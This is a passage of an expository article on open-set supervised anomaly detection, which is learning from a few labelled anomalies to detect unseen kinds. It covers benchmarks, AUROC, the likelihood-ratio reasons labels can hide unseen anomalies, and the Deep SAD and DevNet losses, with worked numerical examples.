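# Detecting unseen anomalies from a few labelled ones, and how the task compares with out-of-distribution detection

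## The task, its terms and how it is tested

Anomaly detection is the task of finding data that depart from expected behaviour, such as a flawed part on a production line or a tumour on a brain scan. A factory might have thousands of photographs of good metal parts and ten of scratched ones. Its inspection software has to catch new scratches and also dents, although nobody at the factory has photographed a dent yet. The ten photographs provide information about scratches but not about other defects.

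Open-set supervised anomaly detection (OSAD) tries to learn from a few labelled anomalies and still detect other kinds. An anomaly is called seen if its type appears among the labelled examples, and unseen otherwise. Most anomaly detectors learn from normal data alone, because anomalies are rare and nobody can collect a representative set. In *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, Ding, Pang and Shen (2022) argued that this is wasteful, since quality inspectors and radiologists find a few confirmed anomalies in their ordinary work. However, a detector trained on those few may fit them too closely and miss other kinds. The paper gives the example of leather inspection, where a colour stain looks very different from a fold or a cut.

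### The problem statement

The training set holds N normal examples and M labelled anomalies, with M much smaller than N. Write C for the set of all anomaly classes that could turn up, and S for the classes to which the M labelled anomalies belong. S is a subset of C. From these data the detector has to learn a function g that gives every input a number, its anomaly score, such that

g(a) > g(n) for every normal input n and every anomaly a, whatever class in C the anomaly comes from.

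In the factory, N is several thousand, M is ten and S contains only "scratch". C contains "scratch", "dent" and other faults that nobody could fully list in advance. Each label marks a whole image as normal or anomalous. The detector need not identify the type of fault or rank dents against scratches, but it must score both higher than good parts.

The formula states an aim, perfect ranking, that is usually out of reach. The formula contains no assumption about how the unseen classes relate to the seen ones. If an unseen fault left a part looking exactly like a good one, no score computed from the photograph could separate the two. A detector's success with dents must therefore depend on something outside the formula, such as good parts closely resembling each other or dents sharing a visible trait with scratches.

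Other papers state the problem slightly differently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution Prototype Diffusion Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, say that the probability distribution of anomalies differs between training and testing. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026), which applies the task to 3D data, tests only on normal samples and unseen anomalies. The factory would want the broader version, because a detector that catches dents but misses scratches is of little use to it.

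### Three kinds of supervision

OSAD sits between two older set-ups, and the difference lies in what the detector has in training and what it meets in testing.

| Set-up | Training data | Anomalies in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-only detection | Normal examples | Any class, all of them unseen |
| Closed-set supervised detection | Normal examples and labelled anomalies of every class | The same classes |
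| Open-set supervised detection (OSAD) | Normal examples and a few labelled anomalies from some classes | Seen and unseen classes |

The set-up depends on the data, so the same network can be used in more than one set-up. In *Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023) retrained DRA, the detector that Ding and colleagues had built for the open-set task, on ten anomalies chosen to cover all the classes in the test. This gave them a closed-set version for comparison. They also excluded two well-known supervised detectors, BGAD and PRN, because the published implementations train on examples of every anomaly type, so no type is unseen in testing.

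The older terms for these set-ups mean different things in different papers. In *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use "unsupervised" for training on normal data only, and "semi-supervised" for training that adds some known anomalies. *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference* (2025) uses "semi-supervised" for training on normal data only, which Lau and colleagues call "unsupervised". The survey *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) reserves "unsupervised" for training on unlabelled data, which may include anomalies.

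*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls the use of "semi-supervised" for normal-only learning "confusing terminology" and proposes keeping the word for learning from unlabelled data plus a few labelled examples, normal and anomalous. A radar study, *From Unsupervised to Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets* (2021), still begins by explaining which meanings it uses. The term "normal-only detector" avoids the confusion because it describes the training data.

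### Neighbouring tasks and kinds of shift

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution a model was trained on, usually while still classifying the inputs that do. In open-set recognition, a classifier has to sort inputs from the classes it knows and reject inputs from classes absent in training. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of these and related tasks, hold that for classification the two are the same problem, tested differently. Researchers in open-set recognition typically split one dataset by class, so that a model learns, for example, six of the ten handwritten digits and has to reject the other four. Researchers in OOD detection train on one dataset and take the OOD inputs from others, for example training on photographs of animals and vehicles and testing whether the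 model detects photographs of house numbers as OOD.

Both tasks are defined in terms of what changes between training and testing. The change is called semantic shift when a new category appears, and covariate shift when inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a model that has learned dogs and cats. If the training photographs show dogs on grass, a dog in a raincoat against a dark background is an example of covariate shift, because the distribution of inputs P(X) has changed but the relation of label to input P(Y|X) has not. A fox is an example of semantic shift, even though it looks rather like a dog. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so a single input can show both.

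An anomaly detector on a nut production line should flag a scratched metal nut. But a classifier that sorts nuts, screws and cables should accept it and answer "nut" under the usual reading of OOD detection and of open-set recognition, because a scratched nut is still a nut. Yang and colleagues classify industrial defects as "sensory" anomalies, which involve covariate shift but no semantic shift, and describe mainstream OOD detection as a search for semantic shift. All three systems should reject a bottle cap found among the nuts.

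The boundary is less sharp than this suggests, because it depends on what counts as a label. If the classes were "intact nut" and "intact screw", a scratched nut would belong to a new category. Yang and colleagues also allow that in high-risk fields such as medical imaging, it may be reasonable for an OOD detector to reject any kind of deviation from the training data. Covariate shift alone does not make something an anomaly, either. A new lamp changes how an undamaged nut looks, but the factory does not want an alarm for it.

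Ding and colleagues distinguish the tasks by purpose. OOD detection and open-set recognition must still classify several known classes accurately, while anomaly detection treats normal data as one group and only has to separate it from everything else. They add that OOD and open-set models are designed on the assumption that no true anomalies are available, though these models may train on stand-ins from unrelated datasets. None of these definitions establishes which task is harder.

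### From photograph to score to AUROC

Image detectors usually work on features rather than raw pixels. Features are the entries of a vector that a neural network computes to summarise the image. DRA uses ResNet-18, a standard and fairly small image model pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs. ResNet-18 represents each region of the photograph as a vector of 512 features, and the later parts of the detector use these vectors to compute an anomaly score.

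To act on the scores, the factory chooses a threshold and flags every part that scores above it. The false-positive rate is the share of normal parts flagged, and the true-positive rate is the share of anomalous parts flagged. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so the factory has to trade missed faults against false alarms.

For example, a test set might contain three good parts with scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, a dented part at 0.5 and a scratched part at 0.9. A threshold of 0.7 catches the scratched part and raises no false alarm, so the true-positive rate is 1/2 and the false-positive rate is 0. Any threshold low enough to catch the dented part as well also flags the good part at 0.6. At a threshold of 0.4, for instance, the true-positive rate is 1 and the false-positive rate is 1/3.

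Researchers mostly avoid choosing a threshold and report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal example, with ties counting half, so for a handful of scores one can count pairs. Three good parts, with scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two faulty ones make six pairs. The scratched part, at 0.9, scores higher than all three good parts, and the dented part, at 0.5, scores higher than two of them. The faulty part therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Calculating the area gives the same answer. The curve is at height 1/2 until the false-positive rate reaches 1/3 and at height 1 after that, so the area is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6.

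A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has an AUROC of about 0.5. A value below 0.5 means anomalies tend to score lower than normal data.

The same five scores show that a single AUROC can hide weaker performance on unseen anomalies. If the labelled examples were all scratches, the AUROC is 3/3 on the seen anomaly and 2/3 on the unseen one. The pooled AUROC of 5/6 is the average of the two, weighted by the number of anomalies of each kind in the test set. A detector that is mediocre on dents could therefore get an excellent AUROC on a test set with nine scratches for every dent.

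AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't help the factory choose a threshold. It also doesn't reflect how rare anomalies are. With 10,000 good parts and ten faulty ones, a false-positive rate of 1% means a hundred false alarms for at most ten real finds. For such imbalanced data, *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) also reports the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are anomalies, so it is low when false alarms far outnumber real finds.

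Yang and colleagues count normal inputs as the positive class, so their "false positive" is an anomaly that the detector has let through. This can cause misreadings, because the choice of positive class changes the false-positive rate. It doesn't change AUROC, because reversing both the scores and the roles of the two classes leaves every pairwise comparison intact.

### The nine datasets

Papers on OSAD in images mostly share one collection of nine datasets. Ding and colleagues preferred datasets with natural anomalies to the common alternative, an image-classification dataset with one class treated as normal and the rest as anomalous. A ship is easy to tell from aeroplanes, whereas real defects and lesions often differ only slightly from sound material or normal tissue. One of the nine datasets, Optical, is artificial, though its makers designed it to resemble a real inspection task. The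 counts below come from the supplement by Ding and colleagues.

| Dataset | What the images show | Normal, training | Normal, test | Anomalies | Anomaly classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 15 kinds of object and surface, with defects | 3,629 | 467 | 1,258 | 73 |
| AITEX | Woven fabric | 1,692 | 564 | 183 | 12 |
| SDD | Production items with defects | 594 | 286 | 54 | 1 |
| ELPV | Solar cells in electroluminescence images | 1,131 | 377 | 715 | 2 |
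| Optical | Artificial images for industrial inspection | 10,500 | 3,500 | 2,100 | 1 |
| Mastcam | Martian terrain from rover cameras | 9,302 | 426 | 451 | 11 |
| BrainMRI | Brain scans, with tumours as anomalies | 73 | 25 | 155 | 1 |
| HeadCT | Head scans, with haemorrhages as anomalies | 75 | 25 | 100 | 1 |
| Hyper-Kvasir | Views from inside the upper digestive tract | 2,021 | 674 | 757 | 4 |

The meaning of "anomaly" varies between datasets. In Mastcam, anomalies are novel geology, which scientists would be glad to find. In Hyper-Kvasir, the normal images show anatomical landmarks and the anomalies show disease. The proportions of normal and anomalous images also do not always match the formal statement of the task. A detector for BrainMRI trains on only 73 normal scans, so ten labelled tumours are not a tiny fraction of its training data. Its test set contains several times more anomalies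 than normal scans.

MVTec AD consists of fifteen small datasets, one for each product or surface, such as carpet, metal nuts or toothbrushes. Researchers train a separate detector on each and average the results.

### The general setting and the hard setting

The two test protocols differ in where the labelled anomalies come from. In the general setting, researchers draw them at random from all the anomaly classes in a dataset and remove those images from the test set. This is meant to imitate a user who has some confirmed anomalies but does not know how many types they span. In the hard setting, researchers draw all the labelled anomalies from one class and remove the rest of that class from the test set, so all the remaining anomalies are from unseen classes.

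Each protocol has two versions, one with ten labelled anomalies and one with a single labelled anomaly. Ding and colleagues pick the single anomaly from the ten and use the same test data for both versions, so that any difference in the results comes from the labels.

The carpet images in MVTec AD, for example, include 280 normal images for training, 28 normal images for testing, and 89 anomalies in five classes (colour, cut, hole, metal and thread). In the general setting with ten labels, ten of the anomalies are used for training and the other 79 stay in the test set. If the five classes are about equally common, a given class has roughly a one in ten chance of being absent from the labelled examples, so these usually cover four or all five classes. The test then mostly measures how well the detector recognises types of anomaly that were in its training data. With a single label, four classes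 are certain to be unseen.

In the hard setting, the detector might be given ten images of cuts and then tested on a set that contains colour defects, holes, metal contamination and loose threads but no cuts. The researchers repeat this with each of the five defect classes as the seen class and report the mean of the five AUROCs.

This protocol needs at least two anomaly classes because it removes the seen class from the test set. With only one class, no anomalies would remain, and AUROC, which compares anomalous images with normal ones, could not be computed. This rules out four datasets (SDD, Optical, BrainMRI and HeadCT) and the toothbrush category of MVTec AD. The four datasets still produce results in the general setting, but those results don't measure detection of unseen classes, since any labelled anomaly comes from the only class.

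Ding and colleagues therefore report the hard setting on six datasets: carpet and metal nuts from MVTec AD, and AITEX, ELPV, Mastcam and Hyper-Kvasir. Zhu and colleagues use the same six, as does the 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues. Ding and colleagues report results with only six of AITEX's twelve classes and nine of Mastcam's eleven as the seen class, presumably because some classes have too few images to supply ten examples.

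"Unseen" classes also vary considerably in how new they are, which limits what results in the hard setting can prove. ELPV's two classes correspond to two types of solar cell, monocrystalline and polycrystalline, so the unseen anomalies are defects on the other type of cell. In Hyper-Kvasir, two of the four classes are different grades of oesophagitis.

Hossain and colleagues use a similar protocol to test detectors on graphs instead of images. Graphs are networks whose nodes represent things such as accounts or products. The researchers give the detector 50 labelled anomalies from one class and keep all the other classes in the test, then repeat this with each class as the seen one.

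Their audit also examines when to stop training, a choice that a table of AUROCs does not show. According to Hossain and colleagues, papers in this area typically report the score from whichever pass through the training data did best on the test set, which no real user could know. They ran two published detectors and one of their own on seven graphs, and scored every run both that way and with the stopping point chosen on separate validation data containing only seen anomalies. Their own detector and a published one, NSReg, each led on three graphs when the test set determined the stopping point, but NSReg led on five when the validation data did.

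## How labelled anomalies can hide unseen ones

A few labelled anomalies can make a detector worse at finding other kinds of anomaly than it would be with no labels. Overfitting to the few labelled examples is one possible cause, but the problem can persist even with many examples. A classifier that has learned from a million photographs of scratches to tell scratched parts from good ones may still pass a dented part as good, because a dent doesn't look like a scratch.

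### Detection as a likelihood-ratio test

Suppose that normal data have the probability density h1 and anomalies have the density h2. The density at x measures how common values close to x are. A likelihood-ratio test computes

L(x) = h1(x) / h2(x)

and flags x as an anomaly if L(x) falls below a chosen cutoff. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, no other test catches a larger share of the anomalies at the same false-positive rate.

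A classifier trained to separate normal examples from anomalies approximates this test. If the training set has equal numbers of each, the ideal estimate of the probability that x is normal is h1(x) / (h1(x) + h2(x)). This equals L(x) / (1 + L(x)), so it ranks inputs in the same order as L(x).

The lemma guarantees the best result only if h2 is the density of the anomalies that the detector will be used on. In the open-set task nobody knows that density, so another has to take its place. A detector that flags whatever is rare among normal data in effect treats h2 as a constant, because L(x) is then proportional to h1(x). A classifier trained on normal examples and labelled anomalies uses the density of the seen anomalies.

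Lau and colleagues show how the classifier fails in that last case. In some regions, normal data are rare but seen anomalies are even rarer. The ratio of normal density to seen-anomaly density can then be very large, so the classifier labels an input there as normal with high confidence, even though the input resembles nothing in its training data.

### A patient with low blood pressure

Lau and colleagues illustrate this with blood pressure, and some made-up numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose healthy people have a mean pressure of 120 and the labelled anomalies are all patients with high blood pressure, whose mean is 160. In both groups, pressures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A patient arrives with a pressure of 80.

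The density of healthy people at 80 is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is low. The density of the seen anomalies at 80 is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is far lower. The logarithm of the ratio is

ln L(80) = [(80 − 160)² − (80 − 120)²] / (2 × 10²) = (6400 − 1600) / 200 = 24,

so L(80) is e²⁴, or about 26 billion. The patient passes as normal.

Moving the cutoff doesn't help. For any pressure x, the same calculation gives ln L(x) = 56 − 0.4x, so the ratio keeps rising as the pressure falls. At 120, the middle of the healthy range, ln L is 8, while at 80 it is 24. The patient at 80 therefore looks more normal than a typical healthy person, and any cutoff low enough to pass the healthy person also passes the patient. More labelled patients with high blood pressure wouldn't help either, because they would only make the estimate of the same misleading line more accurate. By contrast, a normal-only detector that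 flags rare values catches this patient, because 80 is four standard deviations below the healthy mean.

### Adding anomalies spread over the whole range

The remedy that Lau and colleagues propose is to train on synthetic anomalies as well as the labelled ones. The synthetic anomalies are random points spread evenly over the range of possible inputs. In the blood-pressure example, let h2 be half seen anomalies and half a uniform distribution from 40 to 240. The uniform density is 1/200, so it contributes 0.0025 to h2 everywhere in the range. At 80 the seen anomalies add almost nothing to this, and

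L(80) ≈ 0.000013 / 0.0025 ≈ 0.005.

The detector now flags the patient. With a cutoff of 1, the original classifier passed every pressure below 140, while the new one passes only pressures between about 96 and 140. The lower limit adds few false alarms, because only about 0.9% of healthy people have a pressure below it.

The labelled anomalies still help. At 160, the ratio is about 0.0006 with the mixture but about 0.0027 with the uniform distribution alone, so the mixture gives stronger evidence that a patient with typical high blood pressure is ill. The uniform half, though, assumes that an unseen anomaly is equally likely to take any value in the range. If some illness left patients with a pressure of 118, the detector would miss them with or without synthetic anomalies.

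### What the theory guarantees

Training on seen anomalies alone also creates a mathematical difficulty. Give normal examples the label +1 and anomalies the label −1. The regression function f(x) is the average label of the inputs at x. With equal numbers of both kinds,

f(x) = (h1(x) − h2(x)) / (h1(x) + h2(x)),

and the best classifier answers "normal" wherever f is positive. Lau and colleagues prove that this function can be discontinuous.

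A simplified version of the blood-pressure example shows how this can happen even if both densities are continuous. Suppose the density of healthy people rises linearly from zero at 100 to 0.05 at 120, then falls linearly to zero at 140. Suppose the density of seen anomalies has the same shape between 140 and 180. Then f is +1 just below 140 and −1 just above it, and f is undefined below 100 because both densities are zero there. The usual neural networks compute continuous functions, so the network's output must differ from f by about 1 or more somewhere near the jump.

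Mixing in the uniform distribution removes the jump and keeps the denominator from being zero anywhere in the range. The function f now falls continuously, from 0.82 at 130 to 0 at 139 and −1 at 140. Below 100, f is now −1, so the detector should flag low values.

The jump matters less in practice than the blind region. Classification depends only on the sign of f, and two groups that don't overlap are usually easy to tell apart. The jump mainly makes it harder to prove that a network will learn well, because such proofs assume that the target function is smooth.

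Lau and colleagues prove such a guarantee for neural-network classifiers trained with the synthetic anomalies added. If the regression function is smooth enough, the trained network's error approaches the lowest error any classifier could reach, at an optimal rate. This error is defined for the mixture of seen and uniform anomalies that the researchers chose for h2, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will catch real unseen anomalies, which may be distributed quite differently.

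The rate also depends on the smallest of three sample sizes: the number of normal examples, labelled anomalies and synthetic anomalies. Normal examples are plentiful, and synthetic anomalies are easy to generate in large numbers. In the factory, the ten labelled scratches would therefore limit the guarantee, and another thousand photographs of good parts would not improve it.

The number of examples needed also depends on the number of dimensions. In the standard theory of classification, if f has bounded slope and nothing else is known about it, the excess error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions. Halving the excess error therefore takes 2^(d+2) times as many examples, which is 8 times as many in one dimension and 4,096 times as many in ten. Such a bound guarantees very little for ten labelled images described by hundreds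 of features.

The practical case for synthetic anomalies therefore rests on experiments. Lau and colleagues used five benchmarks, including NSL-KDD (records of network attacks), MVTec AD (images of defects) and AdvBench (harmful requests to language models). Training with synthetic anomalies performed better in 19 of 24 comparisons on unseen anomalies and in 5 of 7 on seen ones.

The evidence is much stronger for unseen anomalies. If each comparison were equally likely to go either way, at least five of seven would show a benefit almost a quarter of the time, so the result for seen anomalies is compatible with no benefit. For unseen anomalies, at least 19 of 24 would show a benefit only about three times in a thousand. This calculation overstates the certainty, because comparisons on the same dataset are not independent.

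### Uniform anomalies in many dimensions

Random points cover the range of a single measurement easily, but they spread out very thinly across many measurements. Suppose a detector uses ten measurements, each with a possible range of 40 to 240, and almost all normal values lie between 100 and 140, a fifth of that range. A uniform random point has a 0.2¹⁰ chance, about one in ten million, of falling inside the normal range on all ten. On average, eight of its ten measurements are abnormal.

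Real anomalies are often much subtler than that. A part may be normal on nine features and abnormal on one. The chance that a uniformly sampled point has this pattern is 10 × 0.8 × 0.2⁹, or about four in a million, so a training set with 10,000 synthetic anomalies will probably contain none. With 512 features, as in the vectors that DRA takes from ResNet-18, the chance that a point falls in the normal range on every feature is about 10⁻³⁵⁸.

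The formula for L(x) still works in these cases because the uniform density is positive everywhere, but a network learns from samples, not from the formula. If all the synthetic anomalies lie far from the normal data, many boundaries separate the two groups perfectly, and some leave a wide margin around the normal data where a subtle defect would be classified as normal. Whether the network learns a tight boundary then depends on its design and the features, not on the synthetic anomalies.

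Lau and colleagues discuss the limits of their method in high dimensions, where the argument from the blood-pressure example becomes much weaker. Their benchmarks include images and text, so the overall results suggest that uniform points can still help with such data. One alternative is to create artificial anomalies close to the normal data, for example by altering photographs of good parts.

### Measuring the harm class by class

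Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, measured how labelled anomalies change the detection of each other kind of anomaly. They first give every detector a threshold that produces the same false-positive rate. The relative scoring bias between a reference detector s and another detector s′ is the difference in their true-positive rates:

ξ(s, s′) = TPR(s′) − TPR(s).

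If s is a normal-only detector and s′ was also trained on labelled anomalies, a positive value means the labels helped and a negative value means they hurt. "Bias" here does not refer to prejudice or to the bias terms in a neural network.

The blood-pressure example gives an extreme case if patients with low blood pressure have a mean pressure of 80 and a standard deviation of 10. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a normal-only detector flags pressures more than 19.6 away from 120 and catches 98% of these patients. A classifier trained on the patients with high blood pressure flags only pressures above 136.4 and catches practically none of them, so the relative scoring bias is about −0.98. For patients with high blood pressure, the classifier raises the true-positive rate only from 98% to 99%.

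Estimating the bias takes a lot of data. Ye and colleagues prove a bound on the number of examples needed. The bound grows in proportion to 1/(α²ε²), where α is the share of anomalies in the validation data and ε is the acceptable error, so halving ε quadruples it. In a test on artificial data, with 10,000 normal examples for validation, the estimates varied half as much when α was 0.2 as when it was 0.01.

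The proof assumes that the anomalies in the validation data are representative of those that will occur in use. A factory with photographs only of scratches can't satisfy this assumption. It can measure how its labels affect the detection of scratches, but it can't measure their effect on the detection of dents until it has some dented parts.

### When labels helped and when they did harm

Ye and colleagues used six detectors from two families in their main experiments. The first family includes Deep SVDD, a normal-only detector that learns to map normal data close to a central point and scores an input by its distance from that point. Two related methods, Deep SAD and the Hypersphere Classifier, also use labelled anomalies. The second family starts from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and reconstructs it. The reconstruction error is the anomaly score. Two supervised versions,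 SAE and ABC, learn to reconstruct labelled anomalies badly.

The researchers tested all six detectors on three datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. StatLog contains satellite data on six types of soil and vegetation. The third contains recordings of mobile-phone radio spectrum, which show either normal use or one of four attacks. In each experiment, the researchers used one class as normal data and took the labelled anomalies from another. They then tested the detectors on each remaining class separately, with the false-positive rate set to 5%.

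The table shows the share of each class that the detectors caught when the normal data were pictures of tops. The first results column is for Deep SVDD, which used no labels, and the others are for Deep SAD with different labelled anomalies. All values are averages over 100 runs.

| Test class | No labels | Shirts labelled | Sneakers labelled | Half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 0.09 | 0.71 (seen) | 0.11 | 0.69 (seen) |
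| Pullover | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Coat | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Dress | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Bag | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Trouser | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Boot | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Sandal | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Sneaker | 0.55 | 0.12 | 1.00 (seen) | 1.00 (seen) |

Labelled shirts greatly improved the detection of pullovers and coats, which look like shirts and which Deep SVDD had mostly missed. But adding these labels cut the share of boots detected from 92% to 29%, and the share of sneakers from 55% to 12%. Boots had been easy to detect without labels because they look nothing like tops.

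The average hides nearly all of this. The mean share caught across the eight unseen classes was 0.38 without labels and 0.40 with labelled shirts, so from the means alone the labels seem to make hardly any difference.

Deep SAD did much better with labelled sneakers. It caught nearly all the sandals and boots and many more of the bags, while its results for the other unseen classes hardly changed. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that shirts, unlike sneakers, resemble tops, the normal class. They argue that labelled anomalies resembling normal data force a large change in the anomaly scores, which improves detection of anomalies like the labelled ones but worsens detection of different ones.

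The same contrast is even clearer in the radio data. When the labelled anomaly was a narrowband attack, which differs only slightly from normal use, Deep SAD caught 93% of a second kind of narrowband attack, compared with 2% for Deep SVDD. But it caught only 38% and 50% of two kinds of wideband attack, compared with 99% for Deep SVDD. When one of the wideband attacks was the labelled anomaly instead, Deep SAD's results were close to Deep SVDD's. It caught nearly all the wideband attacks and missed at least 94% of the narrowband ones.

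The results were more mixed on StatLog, where the normal class was very damp grey soil. With damp grey soil as the labelled anomaly, Deep SAD caught more red soil (92% instead of 67%) and more grey soil (92% instead of 45%), but less soil with vegetation stubble (19% instead of 40%) and less cotton crop (80% instead of 96%). With red soil as the labelled anomaly, detection improved on every class.

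The two autoencoders trained with labels also caught a smaller share of many classes, so the harm isn't limited to Deep SAD. Its size depends on the detector, though. With labelled shirts, both autoencoders still caught 90% of boots, only slightly below the plain autoencoder's 98%, but they caught 7% and 16% of trousers, compared with 59% for the plain one.

Similarity is a useful guide but doesn't fully explain the results. The researchers measured it by comparing images pixel by pixel, which puts dresses and bags equally far from shirts. Yet labelled shirts raised the share of dresses caught and lowered the share of bags. The likelihood-ratio account doesn't fully explain this pattern either. In the blood-pressure example, moving the seen anomalies from 160 to 200 would still make a patient at 80 look more normal than a healthy person, so distant labels should also do harm. But Deep SAD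 doesn't learn a pure likelihood ratio, because it also pulls normal data towards a centre. If the labelled anomalies are already far from that centre, as the wideband attacks seem to have been, training would change the scores little. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it separately.

Labelling a second kind of anomaly helped with most classes, but not with trousers, which resemble neither shirts nor sneakers. When the labelled anomalies were half shirts and half sneakers, Deep SAD caught only 5% of trousers, compared with 32% for Deep SVDD, though it did at least as well on every other class. Labelling sneakers alone had left the share of trousers caught almost unchanged, but when shirts made up a tenth of the labelled anomalies, that share fell to 10%.

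These experiments differ from the factory's problem. They used about one labelled anomaly for every ten normal examples, or 600 pictures on Fashion-MNIST, so the labels influenced training far more than ten photographs would. A boot among tops is also a far more obvious anomaly than most real defects. The results therefore show that labels can do serious harm, but not that ten labelled defects will.

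### A case with ten labels

The hard setting on Mastcam's Martian images, with ten labelled anomalies, is closer to the factory's problem. Ding and colleagues compared DevNet, which learns to score labelled anomalies far above normal data, with KDAD, which trains only on normal data. DevNet's mean AUROC was 0.588 and KDAD's was 0.644. KDAD scored higher for eight of the nine classes that supplied the labels, and DevNet scored higher only for piles of dumped material, by 0.705 to 0.697.

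The result fits the idea that labels can hide unseen anomalies, and Ding and colleagues describe DevNet as prone to overfitting the seen ones. But the two detectors also use different network architectures, which weakens the evidence. DevNet uses ResNet-18, while KDAD needs a special architecture, so KDAD might be better suited to pictures of Mars. DevNet with ten labels beat KDAD on four of the six datasets in the hard setting.

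DevNet's own results also count against the explanation that labels from one class steadily draw the detector away from the others. With one labelled anomaly, its mean AUROC on Mastcam was 0.511, barely above chance. With ten from the same class, it rose to 0.588, when it should have fallen if the labels were doing harm. DevNet may have lost to KDAD because it learned too little from Mastcam's normal images, rather than because the labels misled it. Separating these explanations would require training the same network with and without the labels, as in the comparison between Deep SVDD and Deep SAD.

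## Scoring by distance and by deviation

Deep SAD and DevNet are two early methods for learning an anomaly score from a few labelled anomalies, and many later detectors build on them. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Deep SAD, which scores an input by its distance from a fixed point. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (Pang, Shen and van den Hengel, 2019) introduced DevNet, which computes a score directly and compares it with the scores expected of normal data. The methods differ mainly in their loss, the quantity that training minimises. DRA reuses DevNet's loss.

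### Deep SAD: distance from a fixed centre

In Deep SAD, a neural network turns each input x into a vector φ(x). The anomaly score is the distance ‖φ(x) − c‖ between this vector and a fixed centre c. With n normal examples xᵢ and m labelled anomalies aⱼ, training minimises

1/(n + m) × [ Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + η Σⱼ 1/‖φ(aⱼ) − c‖² ] + (λ/2) ‖W‖².

The first sum is small when normal examples lie close to the centre, and the second is small when labelled anomalies lie far from it. The constant η sets how much the labelled anomalies count, and Ruff and colleagues use η = 1. The last term, with λ = 10⁻⁶, penalises large network weights W. Without labelled anomalies the second sum disappears, which leaves the loss of Deep SVDD, a method that trains only on normal examples.

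A good part at distance 0.5 from the centre adds 0.25 to the first sum. A scratched part adds 4 to the second sum at the same distance, 0.25 at distance 2, and 0.01 at distance 10. The outward push on an anomaly at distance d is proportional to 2/d³, so it is a thousand times stronger at 0.5 than at 5. Labelled anomalies that start close to the normal data therefore change the network far more than distant ones do. This may be why labelled shirts did more harm than labelled sneakers in the experiments by Ye and colleagues.

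To choose the centre c, Ruff and colleagues train an autoencoder and use its encoder as the starting network. They pass the normal data through it once, set c to the mean output and keep it fixed. If training could move c, a network trained without labelled anomalies could map every input to the same point and reach zero distance without learning anything.

Ruff and colleagues also tried alternatives to the inverse distance. Subtracting the squared distance of each anomaly gave a loss with no lower limit, and training diverged. A hinge loss, which penalises anomalies only within a set distance, was hard to train and performed worse. The inverse distance gives a smooth loss that never falls below zero.

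The loss depends only on how far an anomaly lies from the centre, not on its direction. Ten labelled scratches could lie on ten different sides of the normal data without increasing the loss. Ordinary classifiers tend to rely on the assumption that members of a class resemble each other. Ruff and colleagues reject this assumption for anomalies, which may have nothing in common except that they are not normal.

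"Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection" tested its method, Deep SAD, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. One class served as normal data, one of the other nine supplied the labelled anomalies, and all nine appeared in the test. With about 50 labelled anomalies and 5,000 normal pictures, Deep SAD had a mean AUROC of 0.726, compared with 0.609 for Deep SVDD and 0.556 for an ordinary classifier with the same labels. The seen class can't account for the whole gain, because even if Deep SAD had ranked that class perfectly, its mean on the eight unseen classes would have been about 0.69.

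On Fashion-MNIST, the same proportion of labels raised the mean only from 0.892 to 0.900, and improvement on the seen class alone could explain that gain. Ruff and colleagues concluded that a detector should always use labelled examples when available. That advice is too strong, because Ye and colleagues later found that labelled examples can worsen detection of some classes.

### DevNet: deviation from reference scores

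DevNet's network ends in a single linear unit, which computes a score s(x) = w·q(x) + b. Here q(x) is the vector of features, w is a vector of learned weights and b is a learned constant. To give the score a scale, Pang and colleagues draw 5,000 reference scores from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the drawn scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the deviation of an input is

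dev(x) = (s(x) − μ) / σ,

and its loss is

(1 − y) |dev(x)| + y max(0, a − dev(x)),

where y is 0 for a normal example and 1 for a labelled anomaly. The margin a is 5.

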